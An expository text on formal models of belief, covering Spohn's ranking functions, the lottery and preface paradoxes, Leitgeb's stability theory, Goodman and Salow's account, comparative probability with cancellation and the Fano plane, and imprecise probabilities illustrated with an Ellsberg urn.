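Spohn's own theory, from 1988, replaces weights with ranks. A ranking function gives each world a whole number, starting from 0, that measures how strongly the agent disbelieves it. At least one world must have rank 0, and an infinite rank excludes a world completely. The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank of any world where it is true. The agent believes a proposition if its negation has a rank above 0.

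Suppose Zoe gives rank 0 to a hen and no dog (w2), rank 1 to a hen and a dog (w1) and rank 2 to a dog and no hen (w3). She has been told that the yard is never empty, so she excludes w4. "There is no hen" has rank 2, and "there is a dog" has rank 1. She believes that there is a hen and no dog, and she is more firmly convinced that there is a hen than that there is no dog.

Spohn's rule for learning A needs one more number, the firmness n with which the agent comes to believe A:

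1. Subtract the rank of A from the rank of every world where A is true. The most plausible of these worlds now has rank 0.
2. Subtract the rank of not-A from the rank of every world where A is false, and then add n.

Zoe looks over the fence and comes to believe with firmness 1 that there is no hen. "There is no hen" has rank 2, so the rank of w3 falls from 2 to 0. "There is a hen" has rank 0, so the ranks of w1 and w2 each rise by 1. Later she learns she was wrong and comes to believe with firmness 2 that there is a hen.

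| World | Rank at first | After "no hen", firmness 1 | After "a hen", firmness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w2: a hen, no dog | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| w1: a hen and a dog | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| w3: a dog, no hen | 2 | 0 | 2 |

After the first change, she believes that there is a dog and no hen. The second change restores her original ranks exactly. This is possible because the rule moves worlds up and down without deleting any.

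Ranks behave like exponents of an infinitesimal ε. If a world of rank r has weight εʳ, the worlds with the lowest rank outweigh all the others, and dividing by the weight of the evidence corresponds to subtracting its rank. But ranks are coarser than probabilities. Two worlds with rank 0 are both plausible, and the theory cannot represent one as three times as likely as the other.

### How far should a surprise move the ranks?

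The *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, from June 2026, compares six rules for changing ranks, none of which has an adjustable firmness. The results below come from applying each rule to Zoe's original ranks when she learns that there is no hen, then shifting all the ranks down until the lowest is 0.

| What the rule does | w2 | w1 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to the worlds with a hen | 0 | 1 | 1 |
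| Excludes the worlds with a hen | excluded | excluded | 0 |
| Raises worlds with a hen from rank 0 to rank 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Puts all worlds with a hen on one rank, behind the rest | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes the best world without a hen rank 0 and the best with one rank 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Puts the worlds with a hen behind the rest, in their old order | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The study tests the rules against the standard requirements for rational belief change, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985. One requirement is that the agent should believe what she has learned. The first and third rules fail it, because Zoe still believes that there is a hen. The other four rules satisfy adapted versions of the requirements, but the study finds faults in three of them. If the agent excludes worlds, she cannot later accept the opposite of what she learned. Putting them all on one rank destroys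 too much information. If two agents exclude the same worlds and both learn A and then not-A, they end up with identical ranks, however much they disagreed before.

The fifth rule is Spohn's rule with the firmness fixed at 1, and it can weaken a belief that the evidence supports. Suppose "no hen" has rank 2 and Zoe learns that there is a hen. The rule lowers the rank of "no hen" to 1, so she believes less firmly that there is a hen. For this reason, the study favors the last rule, which raises the rank to 4.

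This objection counts against a fixed firmness but not against Spohn's own rule, which lets the modeller set n to 4 and get the same result. The preferred rule also has a drawback, because it always puts every world that fits the new information ahead of every world that does not. A glance at dusk therefore changes Zoe's ranks as much as a careful search in daylight. With Spohn's rule, the modeller can represent this difference but has to supply n.

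No rule in either theory brings back a world that the agent has excluded. If Zoe was misinformed and the yard is empty, she again cannot correct her belief, because w4 has no finite rank to lower. The modeller has to give w4 a high but finite rank from the start to make that correction possible.

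## From degrees of belief back to outright belief

When Zoe hears clucking, she believes to degree 3/4 that there is no dog in the yard. Her weights don't determine whether she believes it outright. Ranks would determine this, but they cannot represent odds of 3 to 1.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Jeffrey expected degrees of belief to replace outright belief. Mark Kaplan challenged defenders of outright belief to show what it adds, since standard decision theory uses only probabilities and the values of outcomes. Gilbert Harman held nearly the opposite view, that people have very few explicit degrees of belief. For Harman, someone with a ticket in a large lottery believes outright that the ticket is objectively unlikely to win.

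Anyone who accepts both degrees of belief and outright belief needs a rule that connects them, and a fair lottery is a good test for such rules. Suppose Zoe knows that exactly one of three tickets will win, and she gives equal weight to the three worlds, one for each possible winner.

### Certainty

The simplest rule is that Zoe believes whatever she is certain of. If every open world has positive weight, her beliefs are the propositions true at all of them. They are closed under conjunction, meaning that if she believes p and q separately, she also believes "p and q". Peter Gärdenfors proved that such beliefs also meet the AGM requirements (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's standards for rational belief change) as long as the agent conditions on evidence with positive probability.

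In the lottery, Zoe believes that one of the tickets will win, but she does not believe that ticket 1 will lose, and she still would not if there were a million tickets.

The encyclopedia describes three objections by Roorda to treating belief as certainty. First, people believe that Millard Fillmore was the 13th president of the United States, but they are more sure that he either was or was not a president. Second, if they were certain that he was the 13th president, they should accept a bet that wins them a dollar if this is true and costs them a million if it is false. Third, if they were certain, they could never change their minds by conditioning on new evidence.

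Taking conditional probability as basic, as Popper did, removes the last objection but not the one about the bet, because the agent's present degree of belief is still 1.

### A threshold and two paradoxes

A less strict rule is that the agent believes p if her degree of belief in p reaches some threshold below 1. Richard Foley named this the Lockean thesis, after remarks by John Locke. Van Eijck and Renne use a version in which the degree must exceed a threshold, normally 1/2, so that believing p means considering it more likely than not. They call this kind of belief "willingness to bet", because the agent expects to gain from a bet on p at even odds.

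On this version, Zoe believes that there is no dog. If there is one, her belief is false, although the actual world is open to her and has positive weight. A threshold therefore allows false beliefs even in models where every certainty is true.

The lottery causes trouble:

| Proposition | Degree of belief | Does Zoe believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 will lose | 2/3 | yes |
| Ticket 2 will lose | 2/3 | yes |
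| Tickets 1 and 2 will both lose | 1/3 | no |
| One of the three tickets will win | 1 | yes |

Zoe believes of each ticket that it will lose, but she doesn't believe of any two that both will lose. No set of accessible worlds can produce these beliefs through the truth clause. For each of the three tickets, the set would have to leave out the world where that ticket wins. It would then be empty, and Zoe would believe everything.

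For any threshold below 1, there is a fair lottery in which the agent believes that each ticket will lose and that one will win. With a threshold of 0.99, a hundred tickets are enough, and a higher threshold only requires more. If her beliefs were closed under conjunction, she would believe a contradiction. Henry Kyburg published this problem, known as the lottery paradox, in 1961.

David Makinson's preface paradox has the same structure. An author believes every claim in her book, but admits in the preface that the book must contain a mistake. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims and she believes each to degree 0.99. The probability that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. With a threshold of 0.9, she believes each claim and also believes that at least one is false. The reply that she should not have believed the individual claims is harder to defend here, because she has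 separate evidence for each and they could all be true.

Kyburg responded by giving up closure under conjunction. Foley applied the Lockean thesis to both paradoxes. Following Foley, Hawthorne and Bovens (1999) used versions of the paradoxes in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief* to work out how belief relates to degrees of confidence. In *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, Makinson also concludes that conjunction is unreliable in uncertain reasoning and that inconsistent beliefs can be rational.

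The drawback is that an agent can believe all the premises of a valid argument without believing its conclusion. This failure is limited, because the probability that at least one of several claims is false is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and a threshold of 0.99, Zoe can believe that any ten given tickets will all lose, but not that eleven will. Makinson therefore keeps conjunction as a "lossy" rule. Arguments with a single premise lose no probability, because if p entails q, q is at least as probable as p. For long arguments from uncertain premises, it seems right that believing each premise does not guarantee believing the conclusion.

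Others tried to keep closure under conjunction by adding exceptions to the threshold. Igor Douven proposed in 2002 that an agent should not believe a proposition if it belongs to a set in which each member's probability is above the threshold, but is no longer above it once the others are assumed true. "Ticket 1 will lose" belongs to such a set, because if every other ticket loses, ticket 1 wins.

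An example by Korb, described in the encyclopedia, shows that this excludes far too much. Let A be any proposition that is above the threshold but not certain, such as "it will rain tomorrow". For each ticket in a large lottery, the claim "either A is false or this ticket will lose" is very probable. But if all these claims are true, A must be false, because otherwise every ticket would lose. And if A and all but one of the claims are true, the remaining claim must be false. So A belongs to a set of the forbidden kind, and the agent may not believe A or anything else she is not certain of.

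### Stability

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory, from *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* (2012) and *The Stability Theory of Belief* (2014), reconciles a probability threshold for belief with closure under conjunction by letting the threshold depend on the agent's probabilities. A set of worlds is stable if its probability stays above 1/2 after the agent learns any proposition that has positive probability and is true in at least one world in the set. The agent picks a stable set and believes whatever is true in every world in it.

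Suppose a parcel for Zoe will arrive on Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, and she gives these worlds weights of 54, 34, 8 and 4. The news that counts most against a set of worlds, without ruling it out, would leave only the set's lightest world and all the worlds outside the set. So when all weights are positive, a set is stable exactly when its lightest world weighs more than all the worlds outside the set combined.

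| Set | Probability | Weight of its lightest world | Weight of the worlds outside | Probability after the worst news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.54 | 54 | 46 | 0.54 |
| Monday, Tuesday | 0.88 | 34 | 12 | 34/46, or 0.74 |
| Monday to Wednesday | 0.96 | 8 | 4 | 8/12, or 0.67 |
| Monday to Thursday | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

No other set passes. For example, {Monday, Wednesday} fails because Wednesday's 8 is less than the 38 outside.

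A bold agent can pick the smallest stable set and a cautious one a larger set. If Zoe picks {Monday, Tuesday}, she believes that the parcel will arrive by Tuesday and everything that follows from it. These are exactly the propositions she believes to degree 0.88 or more, because any proposition that is false in the Monday world or the Tuesday world has a degree of at most 0.66. A threshold of 0.9 would not work, because she would believe "not on Wednesday" (0.92) and "not on Thursday" (0.96) without believing their conjunction (0.88).

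If the parcel doesn't come on Monday, Zoe still believes that it will come by Tuesday, and now believes that it will come on Tuesday. Her degree of belief in this is only 0.74, so her threshold for belief has dropped.

Leitgeb proves that this kind of stability is unavoidable for anyone who meets the AGM requirements and believes only propositions that are more likely than not. A critic of stability must therefore reject one of these two conditions.

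In a fair lottery, the only stable set is the set of all the worlds, because any smaller set leaves out a world that weighs as much as each world in the set. So Zoe doesn't believe of any ticket that it will lose, however many tickets there are. Leitgeb thinks this makes good sense, since her degrees of belief give her hardly any guidance about what to believe.

The main objection is that an agent's beliefs now depend on how the modeller divides up the worlds. If the lottery model has only two worlds, "ticket 1 wins" with weight 1 and "another ticket wins" with weight 2, Zoe can believe that ticket 1 will lose.

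Splitting worlds can also destroy beliefs. Suppose the model divides Monday and Tuesday into ten equally likely delivery hours each. The Monday hours weigh 5.4 each and the Tuesday hours 3.4. A stable set cannot contain one Tuesday hour and omit another, since they weigh the same. If it omits all of them, the worlds outside it weigh at least 34 together, more than any single world. If it contains all of them, it cannot omit anything else, because every other world weighs more than 3.4. So only the set of all the worlds is stable, and Zoe can no longer believe that the parcel will arrive by Tuesday, although the probability that it will is still 0.88.

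In another example, by Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin, a doctor gives probability 1/2ⁿ to a patient's surviving exactly n months. The doctor is more than 99.9% sure that the patient will die within a year, but the stability requirement rules out believing it. A set of months ending with month n is stable only if month n is more probable than all later months combined, and here the two probabilities are always equal. If the doctor makes the first month slightly more likely and the third slightly less, believing that the patient will die within two months becomes permissible.

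Lin and Kelly proposed a different rule, which excludes an answer to a question if some other answer is more than t times as probable. If t is 1,023, the doctor believes that the patient will survive at most ten months. In a fair lottery, the rule excludes nothing. But the rule can lead to improbable beliefs. Suppose one answer has weight 10, a hundred others have weight 1 each, and t is 9. The agent then believes the first answer, although its probability is only 1/11.

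### Accessible worlds from probabilities and a question

Goodman and Salow ensure that every belief is probable. In their account, the accessible worlds depend on the agent's evidence, her probabilities, a question and a threshold t:

1. Find the probability of each answer to the question, given her evidence.
2. Collect the answers, starting with the most probable, until their total probability is at least t. If several answers are equally probable, take all of them or none.
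3. The worlds where one of the collected answers is true are the accessible worlds for belief.

The agent believes whatever is true at all the accessible worlds, so for any one question her beliefs are closed under conjunction. The accessible worlds together have a probability of at least t, so each of her beliefs does too.

Goodman and Salow's example is again a fair coin tossed until it lands heads, so the probability that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ. The question is which toss that will be, and the threshold is 0.99. The probabilities of the first six answers add up to 63/64, or about 0.984, and those of the first seven to 127/128, or about 0.992. Before the first toss, Zoe therefore believes that the coin will land heads within seven tosses, although her evidence does not rule out that it will take more.

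For knowledge, the actual world must be accessible too, and Goodman and Salow offer two definitions. One, in the spirit of Stalnaker, adds to the worlds accessible for belief every world whose answer is at least as probable as the actual answer. The other follows Williamson in leaving a margin for error, so it also adds some worlds whose answers are less probable. In this example, those are the worlds where heads comes up to six tosses later than in the actual world.

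| First toss to land heads | Zoe believes it will be by | She knows it will be by (no margin) | She knows it will be by (with margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | toss 7 | toss 7 | toss 7 |
| 2 | toss 7 | toss 7 | toss 8 |
| 10 | toss 7 (false) | toss 10 | toss 16 |

If the coin first lands heads on toss 2, Zoe knows something about the future without being certain of it. Given the margin, she doesn't know that she knows it, because for all she knows, the coin will first land heads on toss 8. If it did, she would know only that it would land heads by toss 14.

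The account also covers knowledge of regularities. Someone draws a coin from a bag containing one fair coin and one with two heads, and tosses it 100 times. If it lands heads every time, she can come to know that it has two heads. If she instead takes a measurement with normally distributed errors, then with a threshold of about 0.954 she believes that the true value lies within two standard deviations of the reading.

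In the lottery, Zoe's beliefs depend on the question. If it is which ticket will win, all the answers are equally probable, so she excludes none. If it is whether ticket 1 will win, and the threshold is 0.6, she believes that ticket 1 will lose. There need not be any question for which she believes everything that she believes for one question or another. A further example shows how much this can matter. Ten people each toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and the threshold is 0.95:

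| Question | Total number of tails she expects | Length of the whole experiment she expects |
|---|---|---|
| What will the exact outcome be? | 0 to 18 | 1 to 19 rounds |
| How many tails will there be? | 2 to 18 | 1 to 19 rounds |
| How long will it take until every coin has landed heads? | 1 to 70 | 2 to 8 rounds |

A narrow question gives her precise beliefs about its own subject and vague ones about everything else.

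The modeller has to choose the question, and Goodman and Salow call explaining what determines the question in a given context an urgent problem. Some questions also make knowledge very easy to attain. If the question is whether p is true, an agent knows p whenever p is true and probable enough, even if she is right by luck. One could reply that no context ever supplies such a question.

Slightly unequal lotteries cause another difficulty. Suppose Alice has 999 tickets and each of a million other people has 1,000. At a threshold of 0.99, Zoe can know that Alice will lose, because the others each rank above her in probability and together have nearly all of it. If Bob then joins with 1,001 tickets, Zoe can still know that Alice will lose, but not that Bob will. Goodman and Salow describe a stricter version, which excludes a world only if its answer is also far less probable than some other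 answer, as in Lin and Kelly's rule. They find this version more attractive, but use the simpler one because it is easier to present.

### What new evidence does to belief

Suppose the first toss lands tails. This is compatible with everything Zoe believed, but on Goodman and Salow's account she now believes only that the coin will land heads by toss 8. She no longer believes it will do so by toss 7, because the probability of that has fallen from 127/128 to 63/64. With a fixed threshold of 0.99, she loses this belief for the same reason. This violates Preservation, the AGM requirement that an agent keep all her beliefs when she learns something compatible with them.

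The example seems a strong reason to reject Preservation. If Zoe kept her belief through six tails in a row, she would have to believe that the next toss of a fair coin will land heads. Stability avoids this result only by preventing her from forming a belief about the number of tosses, as with the doctor.

| Account | Are beliefs closed under conjunction? | Can splitting a world change them? | Can compatible evidence remove one? |
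|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | yes | no | no |
| Fixed threshold | no | no | yes |
| Stability, with AGM | yes | yes | no |
| Lin and Kelly | yes | if it splits an answer | yes |
| Goodman and Salow | yes, for one question | if it splits an answer | yes |

(The answers about splitting assume that the new worlds share the old world's weight.)

The conflict with AGM partly disappears when the threshold for belief is low. Ted Shear and Branden Fitelson proved that belief revision with a threshold above 1/2 and up to about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio, satisfies the basic AGM requirements whenever the resulting beliefs are consistent and closed under conjunction.

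Goodman and Salow's account also violates Inclusion, the AGM requirement that any new belief must follow from the old beliefs together with the evidence. Suppose Zoe learns, after the experiment, that the coin landed heads within seven tosses. She already believed this, but she now also believes that it landed heads within six, because ruling out the later tosses raises the probability of that from about 0.984 to about 0.992. Lin and Kelly's rule satisfies Inclusion, and they proved that no sensible rule can satisfy both Inclusion and Preservation if its revised beliefs must match those it derives from the conditioned probabilities.

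Probabilities may also not be enough to determine outright belief. Lara Buchak discusses two cases in which a bus has hit a parked car during the night. In one, the only evidence is that the blue company runs 90% of the buses in the area. In the other, two companies run equally many buses, and a witness who is right 90% of the time reports a blue one. The degree of belief that the bus was blue is 0.9 in both cases, but many people think that only the witness gives grounds for outright belief, and courts do not convict on statistics alone. If the question is which company's bus it was, all the accounts above give the same result in both cases.

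Staffel (2016) raises a similar objection to the stability theory. If it is irrational to believe that a lottery ticket will lose, or to believe anything on purely statistical evidence, these constraints leave the theory with nothing to explain. Staffel doubts that any theory can account for these constraints if it ignores what a belief is about.

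## Which patterns of belief can be represented by weights

The accounts of outright belief start from an agent's weights and work out what she believes. A modeller may instead have to start from the agent's comparisons of likelihood and look for weights that fit them. Zoe might tell us that she finds a dog more likely than a hen but be unable to put a number on either. *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023) quotes Patrick Suppes's view that people can realistically make such comparisons directly, but not numerical judgments. If no weights fit an agent's comparisons, the weighted model cannot represent her opinions.

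### De Finetti's conditions

We write A ≥ B for "the agent finds A at least as likely as B". In the 1930s, Bruno de Finetti proposed five conditions on such comparisons, for a finite set of worlds:

1. **Nonnegativity:** every proposition is at least as likely as a contradiction.
2. **Nontriviality:** a contradiction is not at least as likely as a logical truth.
3. **Totality:** for any A and B, either A ≥ B or B ≥ A.
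4. **Transitivity:** if A ≥ B and B ≥ C, then A ≥ C.
5. **Quasi-additivity:** if C has no worlds in common with A or B, then A ≥ B exactly when "A or C" ≥ "B or C".

Comparisons that come from weights meet all five. Quasi-additivity means that the worlds two propositions share make no difference to which is likelier. For example, if Zoe had no information and compared "there is a hen", {w1, w2}, with "there is a dog", {w1, w3}, she could ignore w1 because both contain it. She gives w2 a weight of 3 and w3 a weight of 4, so she would find a dog likelier.

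De Finetti conjectured that the converse is also true, so that any comparisons meeting the five conditions come from some weight function.

### The counterexample of 1959

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted the conjecture in 1959. In van Eijck and Renne's version of the counterexample, five worlds have weights 4, 1, 3, 2 and 6. Suppose these are the worlds where horses a, b, c, d and e win a race. The agent compares propositions by their total weight, except that it considers {a, b, c} strictly more likely than {d, e}, although both weigh 8.

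Her comparisons still meet all five conditions. Transitivity would fail only if there were another proposition X with {d, e} ≥ X and X ≥ {a, b, c}. X would also have to weigh 8, and no other proposition does. Quasi-additivity would fail only if we could turn the changed comparison into another one by adding the same worlds to both sides or removing shared worlds from both. We can't do either, because the two sides share no worlds and together include every world.

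Even so, no weights fit. The table shows three of the agent's ties and the comparison we changed.

| Left | Right | Original weights | The agent's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | {b, c} | 4 and 4 | equally likely |
| {c, d} | {a, b} | 5 and 5 | equally likely |
| {b, e} | {a, c} | 7 and 7 | equally likely |
| {a, b, c} | {d, e} | 8 and 8 | left is likelier |

Horses a, b and c each appear twice on the left and twice on the right, and d and e each appear once on each side. The two columns therefore have the same total weight, whatever weights the worlds are given. Since the first three rows are ties, the last must be a tie too, but the agent finds {a, b, c} more likely.

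The problem arises even without ties. Van Eijck and Renne also describe a version, with the worlds named differently, in which the agent finds the right-hand side strictly likelier in all four rows.

### Cancellation

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found what was missing, and Dana Scott put it in algebraic form in 1964. Two lists of propositions, A₁, ..., Aₙ and B₁, ..., Bₙ, are balanced if every world belongs to as many propositions on one list as on the other. Scott's condition is cancellation:

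**If the lists are balanced and Aᵢ ≥ Bᵢ for every i from 1 to n − 1, then Bₙ ≥ Aₙ.**

Cancellation is necessary because balanced lists have the same total weight. If each of the first n − 1 A's weighs at least as much as the corresponding B, the last A cannot weigh more than the last B. The left and right columns of the table are balanced lists, and the agent violates cancellation because she does not find {d, e} at least as likely as {a, b, c}.

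Scott proved that cancellation for every n, together with de Finetti's first three conditions, is also sufficient. De Finetti's other two conditions, transitivity and quasi-additivity, follow from cancellation. For transitivity, the lists A, B, C and B, C, A are balanced because they contain the same propositions, so if A ≥ B and B ≥ C, cancellation gives A ≥ C. For quasi-additivity, the lists A, "B or C" and B, "A or C" show that if A ≥ B, then "A or C" ≥ "B or C". The lists "A or C", B and "B or C", A show the converse.

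To find weights, we solve a system of linear inequalities, with one unknown for each world and one inequality for each comparison. As Ibeling and colleagues explain, if the system has no solution, we can derive a contradiction by repeating some of the inequalities a whole number of times and adding them up. Writing out the repetitions gives two balanced lists that violate cancellation.

When weights can represent an agent's comparisons, whole numbers are enough, but the comparisons rarely determine which numbers to use. If there are only two worlds and the agent considers one more likely, weights of 2 and 1 fit as well as 100 and 1.

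A similar question arises for Leitgeb's stability theory. Suppose an agent always picks the smallest stable set, and we know the strongest proposition she would believe after each possible piece of evidence. While Zoe waits for her parcel, her strongest belief is that it will come on Monday, or, if it doesn't, that it will come on Tuesday. We can infer that Monday weighs more than the other three days combined, and Tuesday more than Wednesday and Thursday combined. Mierzewski (2025) proves in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* that a variant of cancellation determines which patterns of this kind come from weights.

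### Listing beliefs directly

We may know even less about an agent, only which propositions she believes, meaning those she finds likelier than not. As the lottery paradox showed, she can believe two propositions without believing their conjunction, so an accessibility relation cannot always represent her beliefs. A neighbourhood model instead gives each agent a knowledge cell at each world, as before, and a list of sets of worlds inside that cell, called neighbourhoods. The agent believes p if the part of p inside her cell is on the list.

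Van Eijck and Renne place the following conditions on the lists, where a set's complement is the rest of the cell:

- The list is the same at every world in a cell, so the agent knows what she believes.
- The whole cell is on the list, so she believes whatever she knows.
- If a set is on the list, so is every larger set inside the cell.
- A set and its complement are never both on the list.
- If a set's complement is not on the list, every strictly larger set than the original one is.

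Positive weights always produce such a list, which consists of the sets that have more than half of the cell's total weight. The last condition holds because if a set's complement does not have more than half the weight, the set has at least half, and adding another world takes it over half.

### Seven points and seven lines

Not every such list comes from weights. Van Eijck and Renne prove this with the Fano plane, a geometry with seven points. If we number the points 1 to 7, the lines are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 7}, {1, 5, 6}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 5} and {3, 6, 7}. Any two points lie on exactly one line, and any two lines meet in exactly one point. The points serve as worlds, all in one cell, and the agent believes a proposition exactly when it contains a whole line. For example, if each world is one in which a different horse wins a seven-horse race, she believes that the winner will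 be 1, 2 or 3.

Exactly one of a set and its complement contains a line. They cannot both contain one, because any two lines meet. Of the 35 sets of four points, 28 consist of a line plus one other point, and the other seven are the complements of the lines. So if three points do not form a line, the other four contain one. The complement of any set with fewer than three points also contains a line. It follows that if the agent does not believe the complement of a set, she believes the set itself and every set that includes it, and all the conditions hold.

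Now suppose that some positive weights, with total T, make every line heavier than its complement.

1. Each point lies on three lines, so the weights of the seven lines add up to 3T.
2. Each point lies in the complements of the other four lines, so the weights of the seven complements add up to 4T.
3. Since every line outweighs its complement, 3T is greater than 4T, which is impossible.

A different threshold would not help, because every line would still have to weigh more than the threshold and every complement would have to weigh no more than it. The sums would therefore conflict in the same way. Van Eijck and Renne show this in their earlier paper, which takes the example from Walley and Fine.

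These beliefs can also cost the agent money. If she bets a dollar at even odds on each of the seven lines, she wins three bets and loses four, whichever horse wins. This seems a good reason to regard her beliefs as irrational, not just impossible to represent by weights.

The missing condition again compares two lists of sets, X₁, ..., Xₘ and Y₁, ..., Yₘ. Suppose every world belongs to at least as many Y's as X's. If the agent believes X₁ and does not believe the complement of any other X, she must believe at least one Y. Weights satisfy this condition because X₁ has more than half the total weight and every other X has at least half. The X's therefore average more than half, and so do the Y's. In the Fano plane, the lines are the X's and their complements are the Y's, so the agent would have to believe one of the complements. Van Eijck and Renne credit Wolfgang Lenzen with proving that,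 in finite models, this condition and the earlier ones together guarantee suitable weights for the threshold of 1/2. They leave open what other thresholds require.

### A calculus that can add

A logic that has only "knows" and "believes", with axioms matching the original conditions on neighbourhoods, cannot prove everything that holds in all weighted models. Its axioms are all true in the Fano example, so it cannot rule the example out.

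Van Eijck and Renne's comparison calculus can, because it compares *lists* of claims. "p, q ≤ r, s" means that the weights of p and q within the agent's cell add up to no more than those of r and s. A claim that occurs twice counts twice. "She believes p" becomes "not-p < p", and "she knows p" becomes "a logical truth ≤ p". Three of the axioms do most of the arithmetic:

- p weighs the same as "p and q" and "p and not q" together.
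- Joining the left sides and the right sides of two correct comparisons gives another correct comparison.
- Removing a logical truth from both sides leaves a comparison correct.

These axioms let the calculus reproduce the Fano proof. The calculus combines the agent's seven beliefs into one comparison between all the complements and all the lines, splits each side into single worlds, and cancels what the two sides share. To prove the calculus complete, van Eijck and Renne turn the comparisons in any consistent claim into a system of linear inequalities whose solution gives the weights.

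The calculus uses a finite number of axiom patterns. Ibeling and colleagues prove that no finite number is enough for a language that compares only single propositions, unless we add a powerful rule of inference. One such rule lets us assume in a proof that some new claim, like the result of a fair coin toss, splits a proposition into two equally likely halves. The halves act as copies, so we can add up propositions that overlap.

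Comparing *conditional* probabilities also requires multiplication. Suppose an agent finds "A and B" exactly as likely as its negation, and finds A given B exactly as likely as B. Then the square of B's probability is 1/2, so B's probability is 1/√2. No whole-number weights on a finite set of worlds can represent these judgments, because 1/√2 is irrational.

### The urn and the sure-thing principle

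A bare list of beliefs can also become contradictory when the agent learns something. Van Eijck and Li describe Alice, who irrationally believes that her ticket will win a lottery with 10,000 tickets. Her list contains every set of worlds that includes the one where it wins. If she learns which other ticket won and removes every world but that one from each set, some sets become empty, so she believes a contradiction. Van Eijck and Li therefore give an agent a separate list for each proposition she might suppose. When she supposes q, she believes p if she finds "q and p" likelier than "q and not p".

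They use an urn, adapted from an example by Daniel Ellsberg, to show that these lists need not come from weights either. The urn contains 30 red balls, 30 green balls and 60 balls that are yellow or blue in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. Alice prefers bets with known chances, so she would rather bet on red than on yellow, and on green than on blue. But she finds "red or green" and "yellow or blue" equally likely, because each covers 60 of the 120 balls.

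No weights fit these preferences, although they look reasonable. If red outweighs yellow and green outweighs blue, then red and green together outweigh yellow and blue.

Alice violates a version of Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. In Savage's example, a businessman is considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew that the Democrat would win, and also if he knew that the Republican would, so he should buy it without knowing who will win. The version for belief is that an agent who believes p supposing q, and also supposing not-q, believes p. Weights guarantee this, because p outweighs not-p in each part and therefore in the whole. Alice believes "red or green" supposing that the ball is red or yellow, and also supposing that it is green or blue, but she does not believe it without either supposition.

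Van Eijck and Li's conditions allow this because they do not connect the lists for different suppositions. Adding cancellation to their logic makes it complete for weighted models.

Unlike the comparisons in the 1959 counterexample, Alice's also violate de Finetti's conditions. She finds red likelier than yellow, so quasi-additivity requires her to find "red or green" likelier than "yellow or green". She finds green likelier than blue, so it also requires her to find "yellow or green" likelier than "yellow or blue". By transitivity, she must find "red or green" likelier than "yellow or blue", which she does not. Weakening Savage's theory of preference may therefore not accommodate her. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) derives de Finetti's conditions from weaker assumptions about preference than Savage's, but an agent who meets those conditions cannot make Alice's comparisons.

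### One weight function or many

On one reading, Alice is irrational. Suppose she finds a ticket that pays if the ball is yellow or blue as good as one that pays if it is red or green, and she accepts the yellow-or-blue ticket. She is then told either that the ball is red or yellow, or that it is green or blue. In either case she now prefers the red-or-green ticket and will pay a little to swap, although she could have had it for free at the start. If she thinks ahead, she can avoid this cost by choosing the red-or-green ticket from the beginning, but then she is no longer treating the two tickets as equally good.

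On a milder version of this reading, Alice is applying a sensible habit in the wrong place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people suspect anyone who offers them a bet of having an advantage, as Iris should suspect Jack. Alice may fear that there are few yellow balls when someone offers her a bet on yellow, and few blue ones when the bet is on blue, though the same urn cannot have few of both.

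On the other reading, one weight function is not enough to represent what she knows, because it would have to fix how likely yellow is, and she has no reason to think that the urn contains 30 yellow balls rather than 10 or 50. She can instead be given a set of weight functions, which the encyclopedia compares to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. Here each member assumes a different number of yellow balls, from 0 to 60.

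| Colour of the ball | Lowest degree of belief | Highest degree of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Green | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Yellow | 0 | 1/2 |
| Blue | 0 | 1/2 |
| Red or green | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Yellow or blue | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If Alice judges each bet by its lowest degree of belief, she prefers red to yellow and green to blue, but is indifferent between "red or green" and "yellow or blue". This is possible because lowest degrees do not add up like probabilities. Yellow and blue each have a lowest degree of 0, but "yellow or blue" has 1/2. *Modal Semantics for Reasoning with Probability and Uncertainty* (Guallart 2024) develops neighbourhood models that can represent lower bounds of this kind, which cannot be represented by a single probability function at each world.

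The remedy works only if Alice's opinion is unspecific. If she had one precise weight function but could not tell which, her choices would still be irrational, because no weight function in the set ranks all the bets as she does.

Sets of weight functions also have drawbacks. The set alone does not determine what Alice should choose, so the modeller has to add a decision rule. Suppose she prefers one bet to another only when it has the higher expected payoff under every weight function in the set. She then has no preference between red and yellow. She is not indifferent, because raising the prize on red from $100 to $101 would not make her prefer it. Under a weight function that makes it certain there are 60 yellow balls, yellow would still have the higher expected payoff. The encyclopedia treats the ability to distinguish being undecided from being indifferent as an advantage of sets. But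 the unanimity rule does not explain why Alice bets on red.

Learning can also make a precise opinion vague. When Alice receives information, she conditions each member of her set on it. Every member assigns "red or green" a probability of 1/2. If she learns that the ball is red or yellow, these probabilities spread out from 1/3 to 1, depending on the number of yellow balls each member represents. They spread over the same range if she learns instead that it is green or blue. So Alice knows that her precise opinion will become vague whichever answer she gets. Critics of sets of probabilities regard this effect, known as dilation, as a defect.

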